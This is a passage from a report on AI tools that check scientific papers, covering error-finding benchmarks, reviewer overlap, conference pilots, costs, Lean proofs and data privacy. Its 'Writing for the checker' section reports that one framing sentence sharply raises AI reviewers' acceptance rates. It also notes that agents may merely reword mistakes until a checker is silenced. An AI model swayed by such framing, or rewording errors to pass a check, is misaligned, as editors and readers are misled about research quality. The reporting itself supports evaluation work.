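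Access to tools helped the agent only when it used them. Under the short request, it read the paper and wrote its report, and did no better than the same model without tools. Under the long instructions, it wrote small programs to recompute numbers and found 91 percent of the planted numerical errors in astrophysics, the best score of any system. It could also have opened the cited papers, but never did. Skepthical, which the researchers built themselves, is required to fetch them. It found 47 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27 percent. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned enough of that literature to notice a wrong attribution.

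To count false alarms, the researchers also ran every system on copies with no planted errors, then used panels of models and some fixed code to judge the flags. For most systems, less than 10 percent of the flags were clearly false. But among the stronger systems' flags about mathematics, 30 percent were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

These rates may be optimistic. The judges could also call a flag ambiguous, and ambiguous flags do not count as false. Skepthical's own mathematics module decided which mathematical flags were false, both for Skepthical and for its rivals. A person checked the judges' decisions on only one paper, and only for planted errors. The rates also give the share of flags that are false, while an editor would want to know how many sound papers receive a false flag. Skepthical's 2.8 percent in astrophysics means about 3 false flags out of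 106. Those flags fell on one to three of the 15 papers, or 7 to 20 percent.

### Why a second AI reviewer adds less

Two checkers that miss the same errors are little better than one, so it matters how far AI reviewers overlap.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, without a list of the papers' errors drawn up in advance. They judged 92 percent of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 86 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 84 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 82 percent for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 79 percent for the weakest human reviewer. Correct AI criticisms more often concerned something important.

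King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat human ones even more clearly, although the human reviews were written by well-paid experts and considered unusually good by editors and authors. But they compared the overall quality of reviews, and a thoughtful, well-argued review can still miss an error that invalidates the paper.

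To measure overlap, Kim and colleagues paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. A model judged whether the criticisms in each pair made the same point about the same part of the paper. It found a match in 21 percent of the pairs from two AI reviewers and 3 percent of the pairs from two human reviewers.

The 21 percent match rate means that two AI reviews agree almost completely. AI reviews in the study averaged 4.2 criticisms because the researchers allowed no more than five. Two such reviews make about 18 pairs of criticisms, and 21 percent of 18 is nearly four matches. If each criticism matches at most one other, the second review repeats nearly everything in the first. Human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms. Two of those make 77 pairs, and 3 percent of 77 is two or three matches, so the second human adds about six new points.

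The same effect limits a panel of AI reviewers. One AI reviewer made 26.9 percent of the points that a human reviewer made. If three AI reviewers overlapped with the human independently, together they would make 1 − (1 − 0.269)³ = 61 percent of those points, but the three actually made 46.3 percent.

Litvak's results look like a counterexample, since pooling all his systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. But his systems could comment without limit, and GPT-5.5 averaged about 50 comments a paper. Models limited to five points will presumably all choose the most prominent ones, while longer lists leave room for differences. Even so, all 11 of Litvak's systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors, which would almost certainly not have happened if they had missed errors independently of each other. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

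Combining human and AI reviewers works better than using AI alone. An AI reviewer and a human made the same point in about 5 percent of pairs, barely more often than two humans did. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and the scientists judged 82 percent of those correct. A journal that replaced one of its three reviewers with a model would lose little variety, but if it replaced all three, the reviews would largely repeat one another.

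### Searching for counterexamples

Castillo-Ramirez ran AI on a few dozen published papers in his own areas of research. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. Some of the flags were counterexamples to theorems as stated. Five out of five is encouraging, but the tool's accuracy could still be much lower than that, since a tool whose flags were right only 55 percent of the time would get five right in a row about once in 20 tries.

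A group at MathArena, which tests models on mathematics, applied the idea on a larger scale. The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples. They verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, a member of the group, reports the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

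| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, though the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

Gehrunger thinks the more likely explanation for the drop is that some authors now check their papers with AI and fix the errors it finds before posting them. Several colleagues have told him they do this. His other explanation is that recent papers contain more AI-written text, and models may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments. More than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI in August and September.

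If the first explanation is right, the papers have improved, but if the second is right, they may have as many errors as before, in places the usual checker does not check. Comparing papers that disclose AI use with papers that do not would help, but it would not be enough, because authors who use AI to write probably also use it to check. Human experts would also have to read a sample of papers from both periods.

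Chance is a weaker explanation, though the later figure rests on only two papers with major errors. At the earlier rate, 137 papers would have contained about eight major errors, and two or fewer would turn up about one time in 100. The true rate for the later papers could still be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5 percent. Minor errors, which are more common, fell too, by almost half.

A search for counterexamples can find false theorems but not faulty proofs of true ones. The mistake in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper was a faulty proof of this kind, since the theorem still seems to hold. The 6 percent is therefore closer to a minimum, at least for errors that GPT-6.1 Sol can find.

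### Google's Deep Review

Companies have started to offer this kind of checking to everyone. Google released Deep Review on October 14, 2026, according to *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors* (Buntz, 2026). The system divides a document into sections for agents to examine and spends more computing power on the difficult ones. Another agent combines the findings and uses Google Search to check them for hallucinations. A review takes 10 to 20 minutes, and the comments appear next to the passages they concern. Google had tested an earlier version, the Paper Assistant Tool, on more than 15,000 manuscripts at four computer science conferences, where authors could get private comments before submitting.

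On a small benchmark of 26 papers, that earlier version found 26 of 29 known proof errors (89.7 percent), while a single request to Google's Gemini found 16 (55.2 percent), according to Torres (2026) in *No. 030* of the newsletter The Hallway Track. This suggests that the agents are worth their extra cost, at least for proofs. Users of the pilots also reported that the tool had wrongly challenged correct proofs, and a test containing only known errors cannot show how often that happens.

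Alex Byrnes, who writes the newsletter The Red Team of Science and is not involved in the project, calls Deep Review "impressive, flawed, and historic" in *A review of Google's AI paper checker* (2026).

### How much a flag is worth

How much false alarms matter depends on how many papers have serious errors to begin with. For illustration, suppose a checker reads 1,000 papers, flagging 90 percent of those with a major error and wrongly flagging 5 percent of the sound ones. Two of the base rates below come from MathArena's two periods. The third comes from an audit that found substantive coding errors in 26 of 110 economics and political science articles, according to Torres (2026), in *No. 034*.

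| Papers with a major error | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 216 | 38 | 85% |
| 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 54 | 47 | 53% |
| 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 13.5 | 49 | 22% |

If 6 percent of the items checked contain errors, the checker raises 101 flags, and slightly more than half are right. If only 1.5 percent do, it raises about 63, and slightly more than one in five are right.

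If authors are cleaning up their papers before posting them, checkers will become less reliable for later readers. Authors would already have fixed the errors that are easy to catch, but checkers would still raise false alarms. If the share of papers with errors fell from 6 to 1.5 percent, a checker would have to cut its false alarms from 5 percent of sound papers to about 1.2 percent to keep its precision at 53 percent. Recall would probably also fall below 90 percent, because the errors left in papers that authors have already checked with a model are mostly ones that model misses.

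The 5 percent false-alarm rate is an assumption, and it looks optimistic beside Skepthical, which raised at least one false flag in 7 to 20 percent of papers. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because Skepthical's flags include trivial points and the assumed checker raises only major ones. In mathematics, a checker that reported only verified counterexamples could have a rate far below 5 percent. In other fields, the rate depends on the model's judgment and on how well it applies the field's conventions.

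### Natural errors in fresh papers

Nobody has yet published a false-alarm rate for serious errors in ordinary new papers, but a good test could produce one. Researchers would immediately run several checkers on all the preprints that a field posts in one month and seal the flags, before any withdrawal notice or critical comment existed for a model to find. Experts would then judge every flag without knowing which system had raised it. They would also read a random sample of the unflagged papers to look for errors that the checkers had missed.

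A year or two later, withdrawals and corrections would show which papers had errors that their authors acknowledged. SPOT collected the same kind of errors, but here the models' answers would have been recorded beforehand.

The test would have to be large. If a checker raises no false alarms on 300 sound papers, researchers can be reasonably sure that its false alarm rate is below 1 percent. Measuring recall takes many more papers. With a base rate of 1.5 percent, 1,000 papers contain about 15 major errors, and a checker that found 13 of them could have a true recall between about 62 and 96 percent. Adding papers from fields with higher error rates, or older papers that their authors later withdrew, would narrow that range, but some of those papers may be in a model's training data.

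Judging the flags is feasible for a study of this kind. Kim's scientists needed less than ten minutes per criticism, so 1,000 flags would take them under 170 hours, although deciding whether a proof fails can take much longer.

Google may be able to provide some of the evidence sooner by asking the researchers who wrote the 15,000 pilot manuscripts which comments were right. The comments were private and came before submission, so the researchers would have little reason to deny a mistake they had already fixed.

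## What cheap checking does to researchers' work and incentives

AI has made it easy to produce hypotheses, analyses and draft papers, and to flag possible errors in them. Somebody still has to find out which hypotheses are true and which flags are right, and that harder work limits how much research gets done.

### Fast ideas and slow tests

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team took most of a decade to work out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, he gave the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. Within two days it proposed five explanations and ranked his team's own first. The team would still have had to test the idea, but according to Google DeepMind, having it at the start would have saved them years.

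Gary Peltz of Stanford University used the same agent, Co-Scientist, to look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two drugs himself and the agent picked three. Only tests on live human liver cells could show which list was better. In those tests, two of the agent's drugs blocked the scarring and neither of his worked.

Google DeepMind argues that the gap between proposing ideas and testing them is widening in most fields. Cells need time to grow, and automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some kinds of research. The company has an interest in this argument because it makes the agents and wants governments to pay for more laboratory capacity, but the liver drugs are a reasonable example of the gap.

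Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the idea to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly. Tasks are safe to hand over when both costs are low. A task that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls into what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where unchecked output piles up.

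They also explain why people would use unchecked output. In simplified form, a firm in their model chooses its checking budget to minimize

spending on verification + share of the damage the firm must pay for × faulty work that gets through

If the firm pays for none of the damage, its best budget is the smallest possible one. Researchers are in much the same position, because an author whose mistake nobody discovers keeps the publication, while the mistake harms the people who build on the paper.

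### What the checkers change

The weak point in Catalini and colleagues' theoretical argument is its assumption that verification stays expensive. Checking has become cheaper for errors that a reader can find on the page. In early 2025, the first models trained to reason at length found about 30 percent of the errors in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's benchmark of policy papers. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent. The lowest cost of finding 20 percent of the errors fell more than 400-fold in eight months.

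The 99 percent figure applies to papers with one error each. Recall drops when a paper contains several errors, as many real papers do. The models' confidence scores are also too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person can skip.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the models share blind spots. Kim and colleagues' comparison of reviews supports this warning, since a second AI reviewer mostly repeated the first. However, groups of models, most with openly available weights, were among the most cost-effective checkers in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's test. That suggests the models do not all miss the same errors, at least when researchers planted the errors.

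### The price of one real error

The cost of settling flags belongs in the price of a checker:

cost per real error = (papers × cost per check + flags × cost of following one up) ÷ real errors found

The invented checker finds 90 percent of major errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound papers. If 6 percent of 1,000 papers have a major error, it raises 101 flags on average, of which 54 are right. If each check costs $1 and following up a flag costs $60, or half an hour of an expert's time at $120 an hour, each real error found costs (1,000 × $1 + 101 × $60) ÷ 54, or about $131. If only 1.5 percent of the papers have a major error, the checker raises 62.75 flags on average, of which 13.5 are right, and each real error found costs about $353.

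| Papers with a major error | Cost per real error | If checks were free | If false alarms fell from 5% to 1% of sound papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | $75 | $71 | $67 |
| 6% | $131 | $112 | $89 |
| 1.5% | $353 | $279 | $178 |

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms saves more money than making checks cheaper. Halving the price of a one-dollar check saves customers only 50 cents per check.

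A human referee costs far more per error found. Suppose a referee spends five hours on a paper, at $120 an hour, and finds a third of the major errors, about the share that the 203 reviewers found in the experiment. If 6 percent of papers contain such an error, refereeing 1,000 papers costs $600,000 and finds 20 errors, or $30,000 each. Referees also judge whether the work matters, and journals rarely pay them, so these figures are not a fair estimate of the price of refereeing. But even when a person settles every flag, the checker's cost per error is less than a two-hundredth of the referee's. Verification has therefore become cheaper for this kind of error, though not for claims that only an experiment can test.

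Following up the problems a model flags can still take a lot of expert time in total. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a model on 4,452 replication packages (the data and code that authors publish with an article) from five economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78 percent). At half an hour per article, following these up would take 1,730 hours, almost a year of full-time work for one expert. Part of that work is determining how serious each discrepancy is, since it could be a typing error in an appendix or a wrong main result.

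In the same run, the model also extended the original analysis in 923 articles, and someone has to check those extensions too. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

### Why authors check first

Authors can follow up a flag more cheaply than anyone else because they know what they did. Suppose settling a flag on a draft takes an author seven or eight minutes, worth $15, and a quarter of drafts contain a major error. The invented checker then costs about $22 per real error found. Running it is worthwhile if an error left in the paper would cost the author more than that on average. If a retraction would do the author $5,000 worth of harm and an uncorrected error has a 1% chance of causing one, the expected harm is $50, more than twice the cost of finding the error.

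That chance is probably rising, because readers can now run the same checkers on the published paper. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, cheap checking by outsiders makes authors bear more of the damage their errors cause. This fits the fall in errors that Gehrunger's group found in recent mathematics papers, if authors are correcting their papers before they post them.

Economists have a good reason to check their code first. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, found that more than 85 percent of published claims were computationally reproducible, meaning the authors' data and code gave the published numbers. When they varied the analysis in reasonable ways, 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and pointed in the same direction. They also found substantive coding errors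 in 26 of 110 articles. Reproducing a result cannot reveal such an error, because code that counts some people twice will do so every time it runs.

In *AI is writing more research code*, Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026) describe a tool that their World Bank team built with errors like these in mind. The team used to organize rounds in which colleagues reviewed each other's code with checklists. About 15 people took part each quarter, and others struggled to find the time. The team has now turned the checklists into written instructions for an AI agent, with more than 60 checks, so researchers can get a review whenever their code is ready.

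In the first phase of the review, the researcher confirms that the folder contains no confidential data. The agent then reads the code and documentation without running or changing anything, and lists each problem with its location and severity. It also marks whether it could fix the problem itself, would need a fact from the researcher, or must leave the decision alone because it involves judgment, such as whom to include in the sample. In the second phase, the agent makes only the changes the researcher has approved, and software records them so that anyone can undo them.

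The team tested the tool on a small made-up project with three errors that produce no warning. One was a command that merges two datasets even when several people share an identification number, which can match the wrong records. The agent found all three errors, but the test was very small, the team already had those errors in mind, and it gives no rate of false alarms. The agent never opens the data, so it can flag a command that would silently drop duplicate records but cannot check whether there are any.

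Such tools are becoming more necessary as AI writes more of the code. Singh and colleagues cite a benchmark of statistical tasks in economics in which agents got 79 percent of the results right, and 97 percent once they could run and correct their code. In every remaining failure, the code ran normally and gave a wrong number. Researchers have a hard time staying alert for errors that occur only once in 33 tries and come with no warning.

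### AI reviews at conferences

AI conferences have the most papers to check. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*. Verma adds that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, and that conferences and journals almost never pay for it. Submissions are growing in the same way at journals outside computer science. The editors of *Organization Science* reported a large rise since ChatGPT came out, according to the World Bank's *Weekly links July 31*.

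AAAI gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), written by the team that built the system, describes how it worked. A model examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. All the reviews together took less than a day and cost less than $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credit.

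The AI review carried a clear label and gave no score or recommendation. It joined at least two human reviews and replaced none.

In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated the reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, sending in 5,834 responses. They rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap, 0.67 points, in identifying technical errors. They rated AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues (0.38 points), for containing technical errors of their own (0.22) and for wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Those who responded may hold stronger views than those who did not. Authors, who do not have to make the decision, liked the AI reviews more than committee members did.

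About 47 percent of the committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. If these answers are accurate, the reviews helped authors more than they helped the conference choose papers.

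Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64 percent of them, compared with 43 percent for a single request to a model. Some errors the system found were missing from its final review. The stage that assessed a paper's significance found 53 percent of the errors of that kind, but the final review included only 45 percent.

AAAI did not report whether the pilot saved anyone time, and it probably didn't, because every reviewer had one more document to read. Respondents complained about its length.

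ICML, a machine-learning conference, ran a randomized experiment in 2026 that banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited use. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the looser rule were 5.5 to 7 percent longer. In an anonymous survey afterward, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, and 36.5 percent of those under the looser rule admitted to a use it did not allow. Because some reviewers broke the rules, the experiment measured the effect of the rules, and the effect of AI use itself could be larger. The extra length is not evidence that reviewers caught more errors.

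The evidence from journals is mixed. King and Worthington cite two studies that compared AI and human reviews of the same manuscripts. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers of 119 articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews were which.

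At journals, waiting for a reviewer can take longer than the review itself. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) describes a paper he wrote with colleagues that proposed AI as quality control for peer review. They returned a revision in less than a week, but the paper had been in review for more than six months because at least one reviewer was unavailable or did not respond. He still thinks the decision to publish needs an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. AI reviews can improve the paper in the meantime.

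### Proofs that a computer checks

Following up takes the least work in mathematics, when a proof is written in Lean. If one step is wrong, the software rejects the proof, and no expert has to judge whether the rejection was fair. Translating proofs into Lean is also getting faster. Torres notes that Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, a job that had taken 11 days in September 2026.

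OpenAI's October 2026 release shows what happens when a computer can check only part of the output. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 of its manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). About 45 percent of the papers came with code that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians. OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

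That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts for people to read. At a week each, they would take one specialist more than seven years. The work would fall to mathematicians outside the company, who cannot use the model. A week earlier, an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI labs to stop testing hard problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. It warned of a "two-tier system" in which the labs get ahead of everyone else.

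Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a person still has to read the formal statement to make sure that it matches the intended theorem. Lean may not catch a wrong sign in the statement itself. A proof that Lean has accepted may also be so long that nobody learns anything from it. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", his term for breakthroughs arriving faster than people can review them.

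In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) want to bring this division of labor to other sciences. In their system, an AI agent proposes a mathematical model of the problem and lists every assumption it needs. Lean checks the reasoning from those assumptions to the answer. A scientist then reads only the assumptions and conclusions and accepts or rejects them.

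One of their tasks shows why a person has to check the assumptions. Somebody has drawn ten black balls from a box of 50, and similar boxes are on average 75 percent black. To work out the chance that the next ball is black, the agent has to assume how the share of black balls varies from box to box, and has to state that nobody puts the drawn balls back. An ordinary written answer would probably leave out both assumptions. Lean cannot check whether either one is true of the real box.

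Two agents, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each solved four such tasks. The other three tasks were about fish in a lake, salt in heating water and a cooling cup of coffee. The human reviewers had to read 292 of the 2,277 lines in the eight proofs, or 13 percent, and never more than 97 lines for one proof. Several proofs needed four or more rounds of human review.

The test is small, its tasks are close to textbook exercises, and nobody timed the reviewers. Twenty-five lines of Lean about a cup of coffee may take longer to read than a paragraph of ordinary explanation, and the reader must know Lean. The time saved should grow with the length of the argument, so a long calculation in theoretical physics would be a better test.

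Much of science also involves inferring theories from data, as when a chemist measures a reaction and infers the theory that best explains it. No amount of data makes such an inference a proof. Medvedev and colleagues deal with this by adding assumptions, such as a probability model for the measurements. Most scientific disputes would then be about those assumptions, and the computer cannot settle those disputes.

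### Results that nobody can check

A checker can only check what researchers choose to release. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that use AI to do research. Code was available for 83 percent of them, but only 38 percent came with the random starting values or the logs needed to reproduce a run.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, collected 188 projects that AI agents had produced, to test whether the code supported the claims in their reports. They had to set aside 92 of them. Most of these lacked a dataset or trained model that the experiments depended on, ten lacked the code and three had no report.

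Shen and colleagues built a system that first compares the code with the report and then runs the experiments, because either step alone can miss a problem. Code may contain every method the report describes and still fail to produce the published numbers. It may also print the right numbers only because a person or an AI agent typed them into the program, in which case running it would appear to reproduce the result.

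A journal could change this quickly by refusing to review papers without working code and data. Authors would spend an extra hour and save every later checker many hours. Journals that ask for code and data still have to inspect them. Only 31 of 404 manuscripts at the last stage before acceptance at the American Economic Association passed without changes to their data and code, according to figures that Singh and colleagues cite.

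### Writing for the checker

Once a checker's verdict affects a career, authors have a reason to influence it. Ananya (2026) reported on this problem for Science News in July, in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. A change in framing can be enough to alter a verdict. In an experiment by Le Guellec and Kim that Torres describes, four models reviewed 200 published papers. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the manuscript had already been revised, and changed nothing else, the share of papers that the models would accept rose from 4 to 18 percent. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it rose from 15.5 to 68.5 percent.

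A model's overall verdict is easier to sway than a specific flag, because an editor can check a claim that two numbers on different pages disagree but has nothing to verify in an "accept." AAAI's decision to leave out scores was therefore a sensible protection, though its survey respondents still worried that authors would tailor their papers to the AI.

Authors can get a mistake past a checker without intending to deceive anyone. If an author asks an agent to revise a draft until the checker flags nothing, the agent may correct the mistake or only reword it. Checking with a different model from the one the author used would catch some of these cases, and so would asking authors to explain how they resolved each flag.

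### Learning to check

Experts acquire judgment by doing routine work, so if models take over routine checking, fewer people may be able to verify results later. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. They also describe a trap for current experts, whose decisions about flags can become training data for a model that will replace them. For science as a whole, that second effect is mostly a gain because it improves the next model.

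Some evidence suggests that experience matters in this work. In Brodeur and colleagues' audit, more experienced research teams found the published results to be less robust. They may have noticed problems that others missed, or they may have been harder to satisfy. Participants in the World Bank's old rounds of code review reported learning new things even after several rounds.

Google DeepMind suggests that science students may need periods of working without agents, just as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. A journal could similarly have a junior referee write a review before opening the AI's. That takes as many hours as before, so journals will have little reason to do it unless somebody counts the training as a benefit.

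### Trials that count the hours

None of the pilots so far has measured whether AI review saves researchers' time or leaves fewer errors in print. A journal or conference could test this by randomly assigning each submission to two human reviewers, two human reviewers plus an AI review, or one human reviewer plus an AI review. Reviewers would log their hours, including time spent reading the AI's comments and following up its flags. Authors would log theirs too, because a system could save reviewers time just by sending every flag to the author. The software should record who used AI, because ICML's survey showed that assigning a rule on AI use doesn't determine who uses it.

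Later corrections are too rare to be the only measure of quality. If 20 papers in 10,000 are eventually retracted, a trial would need about 23,500 papers in each group to detect a fall to 10 by the usual statistical standards. That is more than AAAI reviewed in total. A trial would need far fewer if experts searched a sample of the accepted papers for major errors without knowing which group each came from. About 1,140 papers per group could distinguish a 4 percent rate of remaining errors from a 2 percent rate.

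A trial of this kind would still miss any increase in submissions. If reviews come back in two weeks instead of six months, researchers may submit more papers, and the hours saved on each one could go into reading the extra ones. Authors respond to how a whole journal works, so measuring this effect would mean assigning AI review to some journals and not others, and counting submissions to each over several years.

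## Who can see what a researcher asks

An author who wants a model to check a draft usually has to send the draft to the company that runs the model. The company then has the unpublished paper and everything the author asked about it.

### What the company holds

Besides the draft and the questions, the company may store the model's answers, the agent's search queries and the list of pages the agent opened. The searches alone can reveal an unpublished idea, for example when someone asks for every paper on an obscure lemma and then for counterexamples to one particular extension of it. An author's replies to flags are also sensitive, because they record which weaknesses the author knew about before publishing.

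How long the company keeps all this depends mostly on the type of account. The table gives OpenAI's rules as of October 2025, mainly from its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The API is the connection other software uses to send requests to a model.

| Product | Does OpenAI train on it by default? | How long OpenAI keeps it | Did the 2025 court order cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
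| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | No | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu | No | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days | No |
| API | No | Up to 30 days in OpenAI's logs | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | No | OpenAI does not log it | No |

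OpenAI can keep any of the stored data longer for legal reasons. Data it has chosen for training has no fixed limit, and the company keeps it for as long as it reasonably needs it to develop models and for related research, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would keep the chats of consumers who allow training for up to five years, and other consumers' chats for 30 days.

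Commercial reviewing services often run on another company's model, so an author who uses one may have to read two sets of rules.

### When a court wants the chats

The New York Times is suing OpenAI for using its articles to train models. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in the case ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. If a researcher checked a draft on a personal account that June and then deleted the chat, OpenAI still kept a copy, even if the researcher had opted out of training and had no connection to the lawsuit.

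OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. Its duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but in October it was still storing some chats from April to September. It said only a small, audited legal and security team could open them.

In November 2025 the magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The sample is unlikely to include any particular researcher's chats. But removing names protects a researcher who asks about an unpublished theorem much less than someone who asks about a skin rash, because a specialist who reads the chat may recognize the researcher from its content.

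Police can get AI chats with a warrant. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it described as the first known federal warrant for a user's data from OpenAI. Few mathematicians need to worry about this, but a criminologist who pastes in interviews with people who break the law has more reason to, because the researcher's promise of confidentiality does not bind the company that stores the text.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

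A court or the police can only ask a company for what it has kept. The company may also have its own use for unpublished work if it does research in the same field. That possibility became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up," meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

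About a year before the dispute, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began working on forcing, an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, but most specialists leave it out, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Buckmaster says the collaboration was personal and involved neither employer. The two put their drafts into OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and also used Anthropic's Claude. On August 15 they proved that the Euler equations, the Navier–Stokes equations without friction, can blow up under a smooth force.

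OpenAI's account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), starts two weeks later. The company reports that it had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1 it heard rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and it set the model to work on all the open ones. It gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, with and without an outside force. About 100 agents solved the Euler problem without a force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents, reached a forced blowup on September 5, about 88 hours after the start, and a Lean proof followed on September 6.

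OpenAI contacted the two mathematicians that weekend. Buckmaster spoke to Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, and asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. He writes that OpenAI told him the model "did not look up user data" but did not answer when he asked again about training. Just before midnight on September 7, he published the Euler result with his account of the calls.

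OpenAI announced its own proof the next day. The company wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that "no specific user data was accessed." It said the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped, but that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had improved its models. Buckmaster had written, "I do not know whether our data was used," and had said he was accusing nobody.

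A day later the company went further, telling the New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system "in any way, including training," as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the August 15 breakthrough, which matters most, but leave out most of a year of earlier sessions. The quoted statement also doesn't cover Alpöge's prompts, and it gives no reason. There could be a good one, such as a cutoff date for training data or a setting on Buckmaster's account, and OpenAI could easily have named it.

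The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge "removed from authorship" and, when Buckmaster said he might go public, asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he "never ever" asked to take Alpöge's name off his own work and only thought an Anthropic employee should not be an author of OpenAI's proof. He apologized for the career remark as an "extremely poor choice of words." Nobody independent has examined either account of the calls.

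### What the proofs can tell

The mathematics offers only limited evidence about copying. In OpenAI's favor, its agents solved the Euler problem without a force, by what Bubeck called totally different means. If the model had absorbed the pair's drafts, it would more likely have produced a forced solution.

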